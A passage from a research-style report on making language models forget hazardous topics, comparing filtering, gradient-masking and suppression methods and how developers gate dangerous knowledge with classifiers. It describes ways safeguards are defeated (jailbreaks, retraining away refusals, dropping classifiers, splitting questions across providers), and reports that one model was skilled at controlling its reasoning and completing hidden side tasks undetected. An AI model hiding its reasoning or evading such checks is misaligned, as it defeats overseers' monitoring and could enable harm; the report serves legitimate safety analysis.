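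The test also leaves out the wide range of cases between giving the model nothing and giving it the answer, including recomposition. A more informative version would give the model ordinary textbook passages on the surrounding biology and test whether it could work out the answer with their help.

How much this route adds to the danger depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool can also read it without a model's help. That is true of an expert, but a novice who can find the paper and can't follow it would gain more from the model.

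When the researchers applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, those models mostly failed to answer even with the abstract in the prompt. But this worked only while the parameters stayed unchanged. After training on the hazardous papers, every model they tested could use the abstracts, whichever defences it had. For an open-weight model, filtering and circuit breaking together did not stop a user who had the papers and the means to train on them.

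### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards a whole page, even when a page about farming contains only one sentence on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous topic and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

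The first version tested, loss masking, lets the model read the medical words but does not train it to predict them. The second, removal, also replaces each medical word with a blank marker, so the model never reads it. Removal makes sentences less coherent but prevents the model from learning medicine from context.

To express the effect, they compared amounts of computing. Let C be the computing that went into a filtered model, and let C′ be the computing with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. Then

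slowdown = C / C′.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Token removal left a model with 1.8 billion parameters about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. The 7,000 figure appears to be partly extrapolated, because it exceeds the range of compute that the models covered.

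The models also scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Their scores in biology fell slightly, while those in other sciences held up. Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly search for. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

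These chat tests come a little closer to testing recomposition than multiple-choice questions do, because the model has to produce an answer. A model with some biology but no medicine might have worked out a sensible reply about dry lips or a red eye. The filtered models instead repeated themselves or gave fluent, false answers. But they were small and had not been trained to work through problems, so they might have failed even with all the necessary biology.

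The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11 percent of the time. When the researchers added random errors to its output, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold so that the filter discarded anything faintly medical, but this also worsened the models' performance on everything else. Unlearning involves the same trade-off.

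### Confining a topic to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues looked for a method that tolerates labelling errors better. Theirs, selective gradient masking, lets the model see the topic but tries to store what it learns in one place. They divide the parameters θ into a small group, θ_forget, and all the rest, θ_retain, and then treat text in one of three ways during training:

- text labelled as belonging to the topic changes only θ_forget;
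- text confidently labelled as harmless changes only θ_retain, with θ_forget switched off;
- all other text changes both.

After training, they set θ_forget to zero, which should delete the topic.

Mislabelled text falls into the last group, so it could spread the topic through the whole model, but in practice it mostly changed θ_forget. Once the labelled examples had established where the topic was stored, unlabelled examples of it tended to use the same parameters and so change them most.

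To measure how much got through, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007,

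or less than 1 percent. Under ordinary filtering the leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

A second experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than filtering did for the same general performance, but training needed about 5 or 6 percent more computing. One filter discarded only articles labelled as biology. Another also discarded medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, and left the model worse at biology. Articles in those fields contain some biology, and they may also help a model understand it. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, and only the second would be evidence that keeping related fields helps a model rebuild a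 removed topic.

A model made this way was trained on the topic, so it is a less clean control than a filtered one. But it relearned biology as slowly as the model with the stricter filter, which suggests that little of the topic survived outside the deleted parameters.

### Suppression during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning. They again used medicine as the topic and educational web pages as the training data, with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Their filter removed documents, starting with the most medical, until it had discarded a fifth of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents.

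Ordinary training continued between these steps and could repair the damage that gradient ascent tends to do to general abilities. In the largest model, general performance was almost the same as without any filtering. Performance in biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone, and performance in medicine fell much more.

They then trained each model on PubMed, a large collection of medical research papers, until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Adding suppression raised this to 2.09 million tokens, over 20 times as many. This ratio grew with model size, from about 3 in the smallest model.

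Every model still caught up, and even the 2.09 million tokens amount to only 0.01 percent of the text used in the model's original training. Suppression greatly increased the amount of training needed for relearning, but the total remained small, at least by this measure.

### What relearning costs measure

Three of these studies also report how much text an RMU model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one, so their results can be compared. The figures for Rathi and Radford are multiples of what the RMU model needed, and the other rows are in tokens.

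| Study and largest model | RMU | Document filtering | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | 13 million | 85 million; 92 million with the stricter filter | Selective gradient masking: 92 million |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | 1 | 1.5 | Loss masking: 3; token removal: 13 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion | 0.15 million | 0.10 million | Token removal: 0.23 million; suppression: 2.09 million |

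RMU looks better than filtering in the last row because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered. In the other two studies, the RMU model had learned the topic first, and it caught up sooner than any model that had never learned it. The difference in how soon they caught up is a rough measure of leftover knowledge, although it ranges from a factor of 1.5 to 6 or 7 for document filtering.

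The absolute numbers vary far more. A filtered model needed 85 million tokens in one study and 0.1 million in another, though the second model was four times as large. The difference is probably due to what each had to match. The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology articles, and the filtered one needed about 62 percent as many tokens of the same kind of article to catch up. In the DETER experiments, the unfiltered model had learned its medicine mainly from web pages, whereas the others trained directly on research papers, so they could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written.

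A model that never saw most of a topic can therefore match the unfiltered model very quickly on some measures. This supports Deeb and Roger's warning that fast learning alone does not show that a model has hidden knowledge. It also gives the ROP comparison limited support. The filtered model needed so little further text to catch up that general English, general science and whatever the filter missed must already have taught it most of what it needed to predict medical papers. But predicting the next word of a paper is far from being able to do what the paper describes.

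### Low scores and recomposition

Taken at face value, the low scores are evidence against easy recomposition. The filtered models kept nearly all their general ability and much of their knowledge of biology. If they could easily have rebuilt the removed facts from what remained, they should have beaten chance when they could not compare the options, and given some sensible answers about common illnesses.

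However, the WMDP questions were a poor test of whether a model can rebuild a method. Many of them ask what an experiment found or what properties a particular laboratory tool has. Somebody had to observe these facts, so they are more like the founding date of the World Health Organization than like Dijkstra's algorithm, which can be derived. A model could fail all such questions and still work out a procedure that requires only general principles.

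Filtering appears to work less well for behaviour than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples could still draw out the unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as being abusive. Rathi and Radford add that a model trained without toxic text has still been trained on the words such text uses, in other contexts.

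The ROP comparison predicts this pattern. A model can compose an insult from everyday words and a general grasp of what hurts people, which no developer could filter out, but to report a quantity measured in a laboratory it needs the measurement itself. A dangerous technique may require both general knowledge and specific measurements, so the results for facts and for behaviour are both relevant, but neither shows how much a model could rebuild.

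Medicine and biology, the stand-ins in these experiments, are entire fields, and removing a field takes away most of the knowledge that would help to rebuild any part of it. A developer who removed one narrow topic from biology would leave far more of the related knowledge in place. These experiments may therefore make recomposition look harder than it would be in a real case.

### Size and reasoning

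The models were also weak. The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 44.9 percent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent, and they did not train any of their models to follow instructions. Such a model has trouble using the facts it has learned, let alone deriving missing ones. Two of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested were even smaller, but they were better trained, could test their guesses, and reinvented some of the algorithms. Reasoning ability and the chance to test guesses may matter more than size.

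None of the four filtering studies let a model reason at length before answering, so they mostly measured what a filtered model can recall or guess rather than what it can work out. A proper test of recomposition would need a filtered model that had learned to reason about other subjects and had time to try several approaches. Epoch AI's test with an unfamiliar training method had some of these features but did not use a filtered model.

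Evidence is mixed on whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective with size, up to 1.8 billion parameters, because unfiltered models, which were trained on medical text, improved more with size than filtered ones did. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted training data, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of documents that a filter misses, larger models will need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford accept that their trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a topic from a few missed examples or a few pages returned by a search tool.

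They also see an advantage for defenders. A filtered model would have to reason at length in writing to work out a missing topic, which would give a monitor much more to examine than a short answer from memory. This protection depends on the developer running the model and reading its reasoning, so it is lost once the parameters are public.

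## What developers do in practice, and what that can show

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check users' questions and the model's answers, and can block either. A developer that publishes the parameters gives up that control, so the knowledge in the model matters more. Most of the public evidence about these choices comes from system cards, also called model cards, in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model.

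### Who filters, and what they filter out

Most leading developers do some basic filtering of training data for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, including the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025.

However, "filtering" can mean many things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated text. Classification might mean filtering out dangerous biology or filtering out spam. The card's account of training does not name any topic that Anthropic removed or mention unlearning, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so these omissions are weak evidence of what the company did.

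Anthropic is at least interested in removing knowledge. Rathi works there, and Shilov did the research on removable parameters during an Anthropic fellowship, with several of the company's employees as co-authors.

Filtering could interfere with refusal training, because a model may need to know something about a dangerous topic to recognise a request about it. Rathi and Radford cite two studies in which removing unwanted text made it harder to get correct refusals. But their own models, trained without medical words, learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, so developers may be able to use filtering and refusal training together.

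### One model in two forms

The clearest current case of controlling use without deleting knowledge dates from November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations must apply for access through a verification programme.

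According to the system card for version 5.1, Fable and Mythos have identical parameters. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newer system card, finds that the safeguards are again the only difference. Any knowledge of viruses or software flaws in Mythos's parameters is therefore also in Fable's.

The safeguards are mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When Anthropic launched the first version, Fable 5, in June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier detected such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

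The resulting scores look similar to those of an unlearned model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable scored about as well as Mythos where the classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. On one test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A tester who saw only Fable's scores might conclude that it had lost some dangerous knowledge and kept the rest.

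Anthropic had first relied on restricting access. In April, it decided to give an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work because the model's abilities had increased so much. The classifiers then allowed Anthropic to make a model with similar abilities generally available.

Deleting the knowledge would have defeated part of the purpose, since security teams and medical researchers want it. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model with removable parameters, keep the complete version for trusted users, and release a second version with those parameters set to zero. Someone who stole the public version would get little of the dangerous knowledge, whereas someone who stole Fable's parameters would also have those of Mythos. But they tested their method only on small models and harmless topics, so there is little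 evidence yet that it would work on a leading model.

### How well the checks work

Before the June launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

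A reported jailbreak soon led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both forms of the model. Both returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

Even a 99 percent rate leaves room for persistence. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

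1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that notices the first few can respond, so the classifier needs to be combined with monitoring. For models of this class, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests.

Blocking too much also does harm. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that dangerous work and beneficial work can look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom.

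In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

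### Comparison with control-flow defences

Fable's classifiers and shadow stacks both leave useful components in place and restrict what people can do with them. Both can also disrupt legitimate use. Fedora postponed shadow stacks because they might break existing software, and Anthropic's first biology classifier made Fable much less useful to doctors and students.

The comparison fails because the two checks differ in how certain they can be. A shadow stack compares two copies of a return address, which either match or don't, but there is no exact test of whether an answer is dangerous. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same question, and a classifier given only the question could not tell them apart. The verification programmes add information about who is asking and what kind of work they do. A processor can check a return address without such information, because a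 false address is wrong whoever supplied it.

Chains are also harder to recognise in a conversation than in a running program. A shadow stack detects an ROP chain at its first false return. A user who wants to assemble a dangerous method might ask a series of individually acceptable questions, then combine the answers without the model's help. Anthropic might find the pattern in its stored records if all the questions went to its models, but it would see much less of the pattern if the user had divided the questions among several companies' models.

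If the model does the combining, a monitor can look for signs of it in its written reasoning. Rathi and Radford counted this as an advantage of filtering, but the advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

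### When anyone can download the model

A shadow stack protects a computer from someone who can only send it input. The user of a downloaded model also controls the computer it runs on, so they can leave out any classifier the developer recommends. The table shows which safeguards still work in that case.

| Safeguard | What it controls | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | What the model learns | Works | Works until someone trains the topic back in |
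| Refusal training | How the model responds | Works, but jailbreaks can get past it | Further training can remove it |
| Input and output classifiers | Which requests and answers get through | Works, with errors | The user can leave them out |
| Verified access | Who can use the model | Works if the vetting is sound | Anyone with a copy can use it |
| Stored records and monitoring | Patterns across many requests | Works within one company's service | The developer sees nothing |

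Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates the difference. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, built for programming, reasoning and work as an agent. On average, it refused or deflected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

Those figures describe Beam as Reflection released it. Rathi and Radford consider refusal training easy to bypass, either with a jailbreak or with further training. Someone who runs Beam privately can also repeat a request as often as they like without any company noticing. The refusal rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how Beam will respond to ordinary users, but a poor one to what a determined person could get from it.

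This gives developers of open-weight models a stronger reason to filter their data. Three of the documents Shilov and colleagues cite describe open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 3. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood further training better than their circuit-broken one, though not indefinitely.

Recomposition is also a bigger problem for these models, because the developer has no classifier to catch the result if a user can rebuild a filtered topic from general biology. The developer of a hosted model can tolerate imperfect removal because it has other safeguards, and Shilov and colleagues present their own method as one layer among several.

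### Signs of rebuilding in developers' tests

Developers' tests measure what a model can do, not whether it has rebuilt knowledge it lost. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Any filtering Anthropic did, then, did not eliminate that ability. Anthropic may not have filtered the relevant text, the filter may have missed some of it, or the model may have worked out part of the topic from general science. Only the last would be recomposition, and public information isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

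One result from June comes closer. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the way a simple virus used in gene therapy assembles its outer shell. The laboratory results were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised them, and Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. Its Mythos-class models still outperformed specialised protein models, using only their reasoning about biology.

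The test shows that a general model can predict some facts that scientists otherwise have to measure. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' terms, those facts were on the frontier and not arbitrary, so it is less safe to assume that removed laboratory knowledge will stay removed. But Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest trait of such a virus to predict, and predicting one property is much easier than working out a complete procedure. The model also still had its knowledge of virology, much of which a developer worried about viruses would have tried to remove.

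Results for Mythos 5.2 suggest that having the knowledge is not enough to produce a workable plan. In trials described in the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, teams used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the second. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and computational analysis, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

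A model rebuilding a missing topic would need the same judgement but have less knowledge to apply it to. These trials therefore suggest that models can't yet easily recompose knowledge of complex laboratory work. They provide little evidence about software, where a model can test its guesses with little effort.

Anthropic's choice of safeguards is not evidence for or against the ROP prediction either. The company kept the knowledge in Fable because it wanted to sell the same model to approved users, and it could afford to run classifiers on every request. A developer with different customers, or without the means to monitor them, might prefer to remove the knowledge, even imperfectly.

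Outside researchers could use open-weight models to run the test that the filtering studies left out, giving a filtered model time to reason without a classifier interfering. To interpret a success, they would need to know what the developer had filtered out and how much the filter had missed. They would also need an unfiltered version for comparison, and most research groups can't train one at the scale of gpt-oss or Beam.
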